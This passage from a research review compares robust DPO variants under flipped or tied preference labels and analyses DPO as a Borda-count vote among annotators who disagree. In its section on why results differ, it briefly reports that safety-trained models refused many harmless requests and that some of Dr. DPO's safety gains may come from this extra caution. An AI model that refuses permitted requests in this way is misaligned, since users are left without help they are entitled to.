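An untuned $\beta$ is a particular problem in noise tests. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best $\beta$ for DPO ranged from 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.1 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and it may also change as labels get noisier. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference, which limits the damage from wrong labels. Many robust losses also weaken some updates. If experimenters keep DPO's $\beta$ and learning rate the same at every noise level, they can't tell whether a robust loss does better because it separates wrong labels from correct ones or only because it changes the model less.

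The assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ can also bias the test. Giving rDPO the correct rate at each noise level shows how well it could work, but developers don't normally know that rate. Fixing $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 throughout is more realistic but can be too harsh a test, because rDPO would undo only a small part of the noise at a 30% flip rate.

Developers could choose $\varepsilon$ on held-out labels that are as noisy as the training labels. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, the methods still rank correctly on average, but the measured differences between them shrink. At a 30% flip rate, detecting a difference takes about six times as many pairs as with clean labels. If developers instead have a large set of clean labels for tuning, a fair comparison should let plain DPO train on those labels too.

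### How many test prompts are enough?

Even after equal tuning, small test sets can produce differences by chance. For a win rate $w$ measured on $n$ prompts, counting each as a win or a loss, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

Cho and colleagues report their main flip test on the Vicuna evaluation set, which has 80 prompts. Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/80}$, or 5.6 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true value from about 39% to 61%. The standard error is 4.1 points for the 150 prompts in Afzali and colleagues' length test and 2.2 points for the 500 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' TL;DR test.

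Comparing many methods makes lucky results more likely. If eight methods each had a true win rate of 50% against the baseline, the best of them would score about 58% on average on 80 prompts, assuming independent results. In practice, all eight would face the same prompts and baseline answers, so their results would tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can use this to compare methods more precisely by analysing the differences prompt by prompt.

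PLC-DPO had the highest win rate at all four flip rates on the Vicuna set. This is stronger evidence than one win but weaker than four independent wins, because all four tests used the same 80 prompts and the same baseline model. Narrowing the 95% margin of error to two points would take about 2,400 prompts. Even with more prompts, measuring how much the results vary between training runs or between random sets of flipped labels would require repeating the training.

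## Which variants hold up best when labels are flipped or tied?

In general chat training, PLC-DPO has the best results with flipped labels, and ROPO is close behind. In safety training, CompassDPO comes first and Dr. DPO second. Neither paper compares PLC-DPO with CompassDPO, so their results don't show which is better.

The researchers who proposed each new method also ran its comparison. Their results for older methods are more independent, though they had little reason to tune those methods carefully. Three teams reran Dr. DPO, and their estimates of how much it improves on DPO vary widely.

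### PLC-DPO on four datasets

Cho and colleagues trained PLC-DPO, plain DPO and five other robust methods on four preference datasets without adding wrong labels. The five include RE-PO, which weights each label and its reverse by how likely each seems to be right, and γ-PO, which gives every pair its own target margin. The base models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the same data, so a 50% win rate means no improvement on DPO. With up to seven sets of test prompts per model, each method has 57 win rates.

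| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k | Mean of all 57 | Worst of all 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| rDPO (possibly R-DPO) | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
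| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 12.7% |

PLC-DPO's mean win rate is five points above the next best. But the 57 win rates come from only ten trained models per method, and results from the same model tend to be correlated. Nine of PLC-DPO's ten models averaged above 50%. Nearly all of its advantage came from UltraFeedback and HH-Golden, and it matched DPO on the other two datasets.

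HH-Golden takes the prompts of HH-RLHF and replaces the preferred responses with better ones, so few of its labels should be wrong. A 24-point gain for a noise-robust method is therefore surprising. With Mistral 7B, PLC-DPO beat DPO on 99.4% of the HH-RLHF test prompts, which suggests DPO's answers were barely usable. Four of the other robust methods scored about 50% against DPO, so they presumably failed in the same way. PLC-DPO may have done better simply because its loss stopped the model from changing too much, which can help even when every label is right.

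rDPO's second place depends entirely on HH-Golden. Over the other 42 results it averaged 47.1%. It may not even be the rDPO that corrects for flipped labels, because Cho and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on controlling answer length. Other researchers call that method R-DPO. The citation could be a slip, but if it is accurate, the table contains no result for the noise-correcting loss.

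ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, and the one-point difference came only from Qwen2.5-7B. ROPO's poor overall mean comes mostly from a few bad runs. On Nectar-60k, it averaged 26% with Qwen2.5-7B but 48% with Llama 3 8B. ROPO could therefore work well with one combination of model and data and very badly with another.

Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original HH-RLHF, whose older responses and noisy labels make it a more natural test. Average win rates against DPO were 56.5% for PLC-DPO, 53.1% for ROPO, 52.0% for rDPO and 46.7% for RE-PO. PLC-DPO's lead is much smaller here than on HH-Golden. All the methods got worse late in training, though PLC-DPO's decline began later. The researchers attribute the declines to training responses that were poorer than the model's own.

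### Flipped labels in chat data

For the main flip test, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and compared each method with DPO trained on the original labels. The table gives win rates on the 80 Vicuna prompts. The results without flips come from their main experiment, which used the same baseline.

| Method | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Drop from 0% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
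| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% | 5.0 points |
| ROPO | 58.8% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% | 1.9 points |
| RE-PO | 61.3% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% | 22.5 points |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1% | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% | 19.4 points |
| γ-PO | 52.5% | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% | 21.3 points |
| rDPO (possibly R-DPO) | 54.4% | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% | 27.5 points |

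PLC-DPO and ROPO stayed above 50% at every flip rate, while the other four methods fell below 40% at the highest rate. The gap between the two groups at that rate was at least 18 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only 80 prompts. The order of the top two is less certain. PLC-DPO led ROPO by 8 points without flips and by 5 points with 30% flips, so its lead does not come from better resistance to wrong labels.

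The table doesn't include plain DPO trained on the flipped labels, so we can't tell whether the other four methods helped at all. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports 34.5% for DPO with 30% of labels flipped, which is within the range of the four weaker methods here, although the training setups differ.

Vicuna is also PLC-DPO's best test set for this model. Without flips, PLC-DPO averaged 54.2% over all seven test sets but lost to DPO on MT-Bench (42.5%) and HH-RLHF (45.8%). Cho and colleagues give only charts for the results with flips across all the test sets.

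They ran a further flip test with Qwen2.5-7B on Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. This time the opponent was DPO trained on the same flipped labels, and the scores are averages over three test sets:

| Method | Nectar, no flips | Nectar, 20% | Nectar, 30% | ORPO-mix, no flips | ORPO-mix, 20% | ORPO-mix, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 56.5% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 56.5% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 62.0% | 68.7% |
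| RE-PO | 46.0% | 49.4% | 55.1% | 49.2% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| γ-PO | 47.7% | 48.0% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| rDPO (possibly R-DPO) | 48.3% | 44.4% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 40.2% | 41.5% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO perform almost equally well once a fifth of the labels are wrong. Both beat DPO by a wide margin on two more datasets, which is better evidence of robustness than the Vicuna test alone.

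Win rates can rise with noise even if a method doesn't improve, because the opponent gets worse. But ROPO's 43-point rise on Nectar-60k is too large for this to explain, since PLC-DPO faced the same opponents and rose by only 22 points. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved ROPO so much, so its run without flips probably went wrong for some other reason.

These results are also evidence about which method "rDPO" refers to. The noise-correcting loss should improve relative to DPO as more labels are randomly flipped, but on ORPO-mix-40k "rDPO" went from level with DPO to well behind it. A length penalty would not be expected to help with flipped labels. "rDPO" could still be the noise-correcting loss, but only if the assumed flip rate or another setting was badly wrong.

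### Pairs with equal scores

To test ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and picked the "chosen" response at random. They then trained PLC-DPO, RE-PO and DPO on each version. Against DPO trained on the same ties, the average win rates on three test sets were:

| Share of ties added | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
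| PLC-DPO | 58.3% | 60.7% | 59.7% | 64.4% | 68.5% |
| RE-PO | 46.8% | 45.1% | 44.9% | 51.3% | 51.6% |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew by about ten points. RE-PO, which can treat a label only as right or reversed, gained about five. This suggests that arbitrary labels on near ties harm DPO more than PLC-DPO, but measuring the harm to either would require an opponent trained without the added ties.

PLC-DPO's separate loss for ties may contribute little to this. When Cho and colleagues removed it from training on unaltered UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average win rate on four test sets fell only from 59.0% to 57.6%. Removing the reversed loss lowered it to 51.6%. PLC-DPO also raised its flip weight more than its tie weight on pairs with equal scores. That can still help, because mixing a loss with its reverse trains the model less strongly to prefer either response.

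### Flipped labels in safety training

Liu and colleagues tested CompassDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 26,900 training pairs labelled by which response is safer. Their win rate is the share of 2,989 test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's chosen response. Without added flips, the results were:

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
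|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40.2% | 44.9% | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| DPO | 44.2% | 73.7% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 72.7% | 70.2% | 74.0% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 72.9% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 81.3% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 85.5% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

CompassDPO leads Dr. DPO by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Each lead is small relative to the margin of error, but CompassDPO came first on all four models. Both methods are far ahead of DPO.

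The attack success rate shows the same pattern. On Qwen2.5-7B, the automated judge MD-Judge classified 20.6% of DPO's answers to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 2.0% for Dr. DPO and 1.6% for CompassDPO. The difference between Dr. DPO and CompassDPO is three answers out of 798. On Pythia 2.8B, the rates were 57.1%, 17.0% and 13.0%. The rates depend heavily on the judge. With another judge, Nemotron Safety Guard, DPO's rate on Pythia was 19.2%.

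The flip test used only Pythia 2.8B:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Gain over the untrained model still left at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 40% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 40% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% | 50% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 44% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 76% |

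CompassDPO and Dr. DPO held up best when labels were flipped. They kept about three quarters of their gains over the untrained model's 40.2%, while the other methods kept half or less (last column). CompassDPO and Dr. DPO did lose the most points, 4.8 and 4.5, but they had also gained the most from preference training. DPO lost only 2.4 points, but that was more than half of the four it had gained.

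The top two methods, CompassDPO and Dr. DPO, differ more clearly in attack success. With 30% of labels flipped, CompassDPO gave answers that MD-Judge classified as unsafe to 22.1% of requests, compared with 32.0% for Dr. DPO and 69.1% for DPO. CompassDPO also kept a clear advantage over DPO when Liu and colleagues put all the flipped pairs at the start of training, before CompassDPO's correction for wrong directions had switched on.

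In separate tests, CompassDPO's cap on large losses improved results more than its correction, which mixes in the reversed label. In a run with Llama 3.2 3B, the method applied the correction to only 1,469 training pairs, about 5% of the dataset. A separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in 90% of those pairs, so most of the corrections were probably justified.

When Liu and colleagues removed the high-loss pairs altogether, attack success fell slightly further, but the model also did worse on general knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. Some of the pairs that look like labelling errors are evidently useful for training.

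### DPO-PRO gains most when the labels point the wrong way

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tested DPO-PRO's worst-case training with Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using a reward model to supply the preference probabilities. To add noise at rate $\alpha$, they mixed each probability $q$ with its reverse:

$$q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,(1-q).$$

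At $\alpha = 0.3$, a 90:10 preference becomes 66:34. At $\alpha = 0.6$ it becomes 42:58, so the training data now favours the worse response. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
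| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

The setting $\rho$ allows the true probability to differ from the recorded probability $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a recorded 66:34 preference could be as weak as 51:49, so the model has almost nothing to learn from it.

That caution somewhat reduced DPO-PRO's performance at $\alpha = 0.3$, where Dr. DPO did best. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods on reward-model scores at every noise level, but their table shows Dr. DPO ahead at 0.3 on those scores too. DPO-PRO led at $\alpha = 0.6$, where most labels are misleading and learning less from them helps. Developers who suspect that most of their labels are wrong would do better to reverse or discard them.

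DPO-PRO has a much larger lead in a second test, but the results are hard to believe. In this test, Llama 3 8B wrote rules for deciding which mothers in an Indian health programme should receive phone calls. Between no noise and $\alpha = 0.3$, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% to 63.9%, and Dr. DPO's from 40.0% to 54.8%. Noisier training data should not have improved either method so much, so chance or some unreported difference between the runs probably had a large effect.

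### Should developers drop near ties?

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs whose responses have similar ratings. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two ratings, drew 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2. With smaller gaps, the model also trained more slowly and separated the two responses less well.

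Their alternative, MixDPO, keeps the near ties. It first trains with DPO on the clearer pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. The model learns to write those responses without learning that the rejected ones are worse.

The benefit depends on how many pairs count as near ties. These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

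| Training | Pairs moved to fine-tuning | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond initial fine-tuning | – | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, rating gap below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, rating gap below 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, rating gap below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Moving the closest 12% of pairs out of the DPO loss helped on this benchmark, but moving the closest half eliminated the benefit. Either the moderately close pairs contain useful preferences, or a long final round of fine-tuning undoes what DPO taught the model. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it removed more pairs from DPO and lengthened the fine-tuning at the same time.

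Pang and colleagues also ran identical DPO training on all but the last 7,387 pairs, then compared continuing with DPO, stopping, and switching to fine-tuning on those pairs. Switching gave a noticeably higher length-corrected win rate than stopping, with little change in the raw win rate. This is the most direct evidence against dropping near ties. But fine-tuning on 7,387 chosen responses from clear pairs might have helped just as much, in which case the near ties would add nothing.

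MixDPO's advantage also varied by test. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B scored 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with DPO. The DPO model came from another team's public release, so differences in training may have widened or narrowed the gap. The evidence for keeping the closest pairs out of the DPO loss is fairly good and agrees with Cho and colleagues' tie test, but it is less clear what to do with those pairs instead.

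These "near ties" are pairs of responses that GPT-4 rated similarly. People might disagree strongly about some of them, and dropping those pairs would remove evidence of dissent along with the noise.

### Why do results for the same method differ so much?

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, who introduced rDPO, tested it on generating positive film reviews with the IMDb dataset and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They report that it resisted flipped labels better than DPO and cDPO. Wu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. DPO, used similar tasks and report gains with and without added noise. In their IMDb runs, flipping 40% of the labels seriously hurt DPO's performance, and lowering $\beta$ did not restore it.

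Later teams' reruns allow a comparison. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the opponents and judges differ between rows.

| Test | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues: chat data, no flips, all 57 results | 50% by definition | 55.5%* | 50.3% | 46.7% | PLC-DPO 60.5% |
| Cho and colleagues: Nectar-60k, 30% flips | 50% by definition | 48.1%* | 54.3% | 69.3% | PLC-DPO 72.3% |
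| Cho and colleagues: ORPO-mix-40k, 30% flips | 50% by definition | 41.5%* | 51.9% | 68.7% | PLC-DPO 69.5% |
| Liu and colleagues: safety, Qwen2.5-7B, no flips | 75.8% | 82.7% | 88.9% | – | CompassDPO 90.2% |
| Liu and colleagues: safety, Pythia 2.8B, 30% flips | 41.8% | 43.0% | 52.9% | – | CompassDPO 55.1% |
| Kim and colleagues: UltraFeedback, no noise | 43.8% | – | 44.9% | – | DPO-PRO 43.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: UltraFeedback, $\alpha=0.3$ | 36.2% | – | 38.8% | – | DPO-PRO 35.2% |

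*Possibly R-DPO, the length-control method.

Dr. DPO beat DPO in all four tests that trained both methods at a 30% noise rate. Its lead ranged from about 2 points in chat training to 11 in safety training. The lead varied just as much without flipped labels, even on the same base model. On Qwen2.5-7B, Dr. DPO led by 13 points in the safety test but was about level with DPO in Cho and colleagues' tests.

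Liu and colleagues compared Dr. DPO and DPO with the dataset's chosen responses, while Cho and colleagues compared the two methods with each other. This doesn't fully explain the difference in their results. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for these comparisons, Liu and colleagues' win rates of 88.9% for Dr. DPO and 75.8% for DPO imply that Dr. DPO would beat DPO about 72% of the time, but Cho and colleagues found about 50%.

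The task explains much of the gap. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on helpfulness labels from HH-RLHF, Dr. DPO led DPO by 2.6 points, compared with 10.1 points in safety training with the same model. DPO was already winning more often on helpfulness, which left less room for improvement, but Dr. DPO also removed a smaller share of DPO's losses there (12%, compared with 38% in safety). Kim and colleagues' small leads for Dr. DPO on UltraFeedback fit the same pattern.

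Safety training may favour Dr. DPO because a model can often satisfy the judge by refusing. All the trained models that Liu and colleagues tested refused many harmless requests that looked risky. Dr. DPO refused more of them than CompassDPO, which refused more than DPO. Some of Dr. DPO's safety advantage could therefore come from greater caution, which would not help on most chat prompts.

The value of $\beta$ could also matter. Liu and colleagues used 0.1, while Cho and colleagues used 0.01. Dr. DPO's weights depend on the margin, which is proportional to $\beta$. Take two pairs whose log-ratio differences are 20 and −20, with $\beta' = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ their margins are 2 and −2, and Dr. DPO weights the first pair's gradient 7.4 times as heavily as the second's. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is only 1.2, so Dr. DPO would behave almost like DPO. Neither team varied $\beta$ to check this.

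DPO may also have been undertrained in the safety tests. Without added flips, rDPO beat DPO by 7 to 13 points on the three larger models, while cDPO did worse than DPO on all three. The rDPO loss pushes harder on every pair than DPO, and cDPO pushes less, so the ranking could reflect how much each model learned in one epoch at a shared learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. A longer run gives some evidence against undertraining. When Liu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for three epochs, its accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell, but they didn't report a test with a higher learning rate.

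**The judge** also affects the size of PLC-DPO's lead. Cho and colleagues had both Skywork and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same Vicuna answers from Qwen2.5-7B. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 76.9% with Skywork and 61.3% with Claude, while ROPO's was 71.9% and 55.0%. PLC-DPO stayed ahead of ROPO, but its margin above 50% shrank by more than half. On 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Claude gave PLC-DPO 56.8% and ROPO 56.5%, a difference of half a win.

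Chance accounts for some of the remaining differences. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three random seeds and compared every run with the first. Their win rate on Vicuna averaged 41.3%. If the first run scored 50% against itself, the other two averaged only 37%, so changing the seed alone shifted DPO's win rate by about 13 points. PLC-DPO averaged 66.3% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and ROPO averaged 58.5%. In single runs on UltraFeedback, ROPO had scored between 71% and 74% on Vicuna with every model larger than 1.5 billion parameters.

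The results for PLC-DPO's default recipe are another sign of this variation. With Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, it averaged 65.7% on three test sets in the main comparison but 58.3% in a later test of different settings. That seven-point gap is larger than PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO in most of the tests with flipped labels. In the later test, 24 alternative settings scored between 52.9% and 64.4%, so PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO on UltraFeedback doesn't depend on a single favorable setting.

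## What does DPO do with votes from people who disagree?

DPO combines the votes of people who disagree into a single ranking of the responses, so it works as a voting rule even though it was not designed as one. The ranking is a compromise because, unlike with flipped labels, there is no correct answer to recover. It follows the Borda count, a long-established voting method.

### DPO as a Borda count

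In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Shirali and colleagues use a version for pairwise votes, the **normalised Borda count**. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\text{NBC}(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

Here $D(y')$ is the share of $y'$ among the responses sampled for the prompt, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of votes that $y$ gets against $y'$, with $P(y \succ y) = 0.5$.

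To see why DPO follows this count, write $h(y) = \beta g(y)$ for a response's implicit reward, so that the margin between two responses is $h(y) - h(y')$. On a single pair with vote share $p$, DPO settles where $\sigma(m) = p$. With several responses to the same prompt, raising $h(y)$ changes the margin of $y$ against every alternative at once. DPO then settles where the errors cancel on average:

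$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(h(y)-h(y')\big) = \text{NBC}(y).$$

The left side is the model's estimate of how often $y$ beats an alternative. It is the same increasing function of $h(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) established this result for reward models, and Shirali and colleagues adapted it to DPO.

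The argument assumes unlimited data, a model that can set each response's probability freely, and pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution $D$. It also covers only the implicit reward, not which response the trained model is most likely to write. If a prompt has only two responses, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. A third response can then matter only through what the model generalises from other prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

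Most corrections for label noise don't change this ranking. Shirali and colleagues point out that IPO also follows the Borda count. cDPO and rDPO replace each vote share $p$ with a linear function of $p$ that leaves 50% unchanged, so they produce the same order as DPO (for rDPO, as long as its loss has a finite minimum).

### A third response can reverse the order

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups. Group A values response $y_1$ at 6 and $y_2$ at 1, while group B values them at 3 and 9. The average reward is 4.5 for $y_1$ and 5 for $y_2$. Response $y_2$ also narrowly wins the vote, so DPO and the average reward both rank it higher.

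Now add a response $y_3$ that both groups value at 2. The Bradley-Terry model gives these vote shares:

| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$ | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| $y_1$ preferred to $y_3$ | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% |
| $y_2$ preferred to $y_3$ | 26.9% | 99.9% | 63.4% |

If all three responses are equally common in the data, the Borda counts are

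$$\text{NBC}(y_1) = \frac{0.500 + 0.498 + 0.857}{3} \approx 0.62,$$

$$\text{NBC}(y_2) = \frac{0.502 + 0.500 + 0.634}{3} \approx 0.55,$$

and about 0.34 for $y_3$. DPO now ranks $y_1$ first, although nobody has changed their mind about $y_1$ or $y_2$, and $y_3$ is nobody's favourite.

The reversal happens because a vote share cannot exceed 100%. Group B prefers $y_2$ to $y_3$ by 7 points, so $y_2$ gets 99.9% of that group's votes. Group A prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$ by only 4 points, but $y_1$ still gets 98.2% of group A's votes. Group B's extra 3 points therefore raise the vote share by less than two percentage points.

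DPO also gets the original contest between $y_1$ and $y_2$ wrong. With one implicit reward per response, it can't match all three vote shares, and its best fit has $y_1$ beating $y_2$ 58% of the time, when the true figure is 49.8%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like rules, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as $y_2$ does here.

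In this example, the average reward falls only slightly, from 5 to 4.5. A second example shows that DPO can also favour a response that few people prefer. One group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count, by 0.502 to 0.499.

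### The choice of pairs affects the result

Because $D$ appears in the Borda count, DPO's ranking depends on which responses the developers sampled. In a variant of the three-response example where both groups value $y_3$ at 4, raising $y_3$'s share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% puts $y_1$ ahead of $y_2$. More data wouldn't remove this dependence, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

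Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer option, then calculated the Borda ranking under different sampling distributions. Moving away from uniform sampling could change the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

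In one survey question, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under uniform sampling, the Borda count ranked the third of the four options highest, though it was only each political group's second or third choice. The average reward favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". The results show that real divisions of opinion can produce this effect, but the rewards were estimated from survey shares, and people were describing their own plans rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers.

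The number of comparisons per pair can reverse an order even when everyone agrees, as in the earlier toy example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The paper proves that DPO picks the closest implicit reward the model can express, with each pair's error weighted by how often the data include that pair:

$$\min_{r}\;\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(P^*(y \succ y')\,\big\|\,P_r(y \succ y')\big).$$

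Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons, $P^*$ is the true vote share, $P_r$ is the share that the implicit reward $r$ predicts, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $P^*$ and $P_r$. In the toy example, DPO fit the pair with the most comparisons at the expense of two others, and the average reward fell from 1.00 before training to about 0.89.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives every training response an adjustable offset, which lets the loss fit preferences that the model can't represent. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes that wouldn't affect the ideal RLHF solution. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 39.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training.

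AuxDPO corrects errors caused by a model that is too rigid, but it doesn't address disagreement between people. Even a perfectly flexible model would fit one reward to everybody's votes, and that reward would rank responses by Borda count. A large language model trained on real votes may have both problems, and we can't tell from an unexpected ranking which one caused it.

### When a minority objects strongly

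In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value $y_1$ at 0.5 and $y_2$ at 1, a mild preference for $y_2$. The remaining 10% find $y_2$ offensive and value it at −10, against 0.5 for $y_1$. The average reward is 0.5 for $y_1$ and −0.1 for $y_2$, so it favours $y_1$. The vote goes the other way:

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1) = 0.9\,\sigma(0.5) + 0.1\,\sigma(-10.5) \approx 0.56.$$

The Borda counts are 0.53 for $y_2$ and 0.47 for $y_1$, so DPO sides with the majority.

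The votes barely reflect how strongly the minority objects. If the 10% valued $y_2$ at −3 instead of −10, $y_2$ would have the higher average reward, 0.6 against 0.5 for $y_1$, but its vote share would rise only from 56.0% to 56.3%. If the majority's preference were also slightly weaker, the share would stay at 56.0%. The same votes can therefore come from a population where $y_1$ has the higher average reward or from one where $y_2$ does.

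*Distributional Preference Learning* describes a similar case, in which preference learning gave too little weight to low-income students who cared a lot about information on Pell Grants, US government grants for students in need. A minority that cares strongly about an answer gets barely more influence than one that cares moderately.

### What annotator information can add

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably use anonymous votes to rank responses by average reward if there are at least two types of people. They then ask how much developers would need to know about the annotators to do this.

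**Two votes from the same person** are enough for a partial correction. When people disagree, the pooled vote share differs from the share that the average reward would produce, and the gap depends mainly on how much individual rewards vary. Pairs of votes from the same person reveal this variation. In the 90:10 example, a person asked twice would choose $y_2$ both times with probability 34.9%. If everyone had a 56% chance of choosing $y_2$, that probability would be 31.4%. Annotators don't have to answer the same question twice, because a separate model can use votes on different questions to learn how one person's choices are related.

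In a simulation with three groups, this correction moved DPO towards the responses with the highest average reward. But it is an approximation for modest differences between people, and it would not fix the 90:10 case. At the strength the theory recommends, a model that starts from a margin of zero would settle at about 57% for $y_2$, slightly further from the response with the higher average reward than plain DPO.

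**A vote from every type of person on every pair** is enough to learn the right ranking exactly. When the groups are equally large, the method trains only on the pairs where all the groups agree. This recovers the strength of preference, which is lost when votes are pooled. In the original two-response example, both groups choose $y_1$ with probability 0.25% and both choose $y_2$ with probability 0.67%. When the groups agree, the odds of $y_2$ over $y_1$ are $e^1$, and the exponent is the sum of the two groups' reward differences, $-5 + 6 = 1$.

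The drawback is that more than 99% of the pairs in this example are unused. Shirali and colleagues study losses that train the model directly on the votes and depend on the responses only through the model's and the reference model's probabilities. They prove that, with more than three types of people, any such loss that finds the right answer must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

The researchers tested the unanimous-vote loss by training Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The model's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous votes. To get enough unanimous pairs, they redrew the simulated votes until all three types agreed, which can't be done with real annotators. A more practical alternative is to train a reward model for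 each type, average their scores and relabel the data, though this requires training and storing several models.

### How much can DPO lose?

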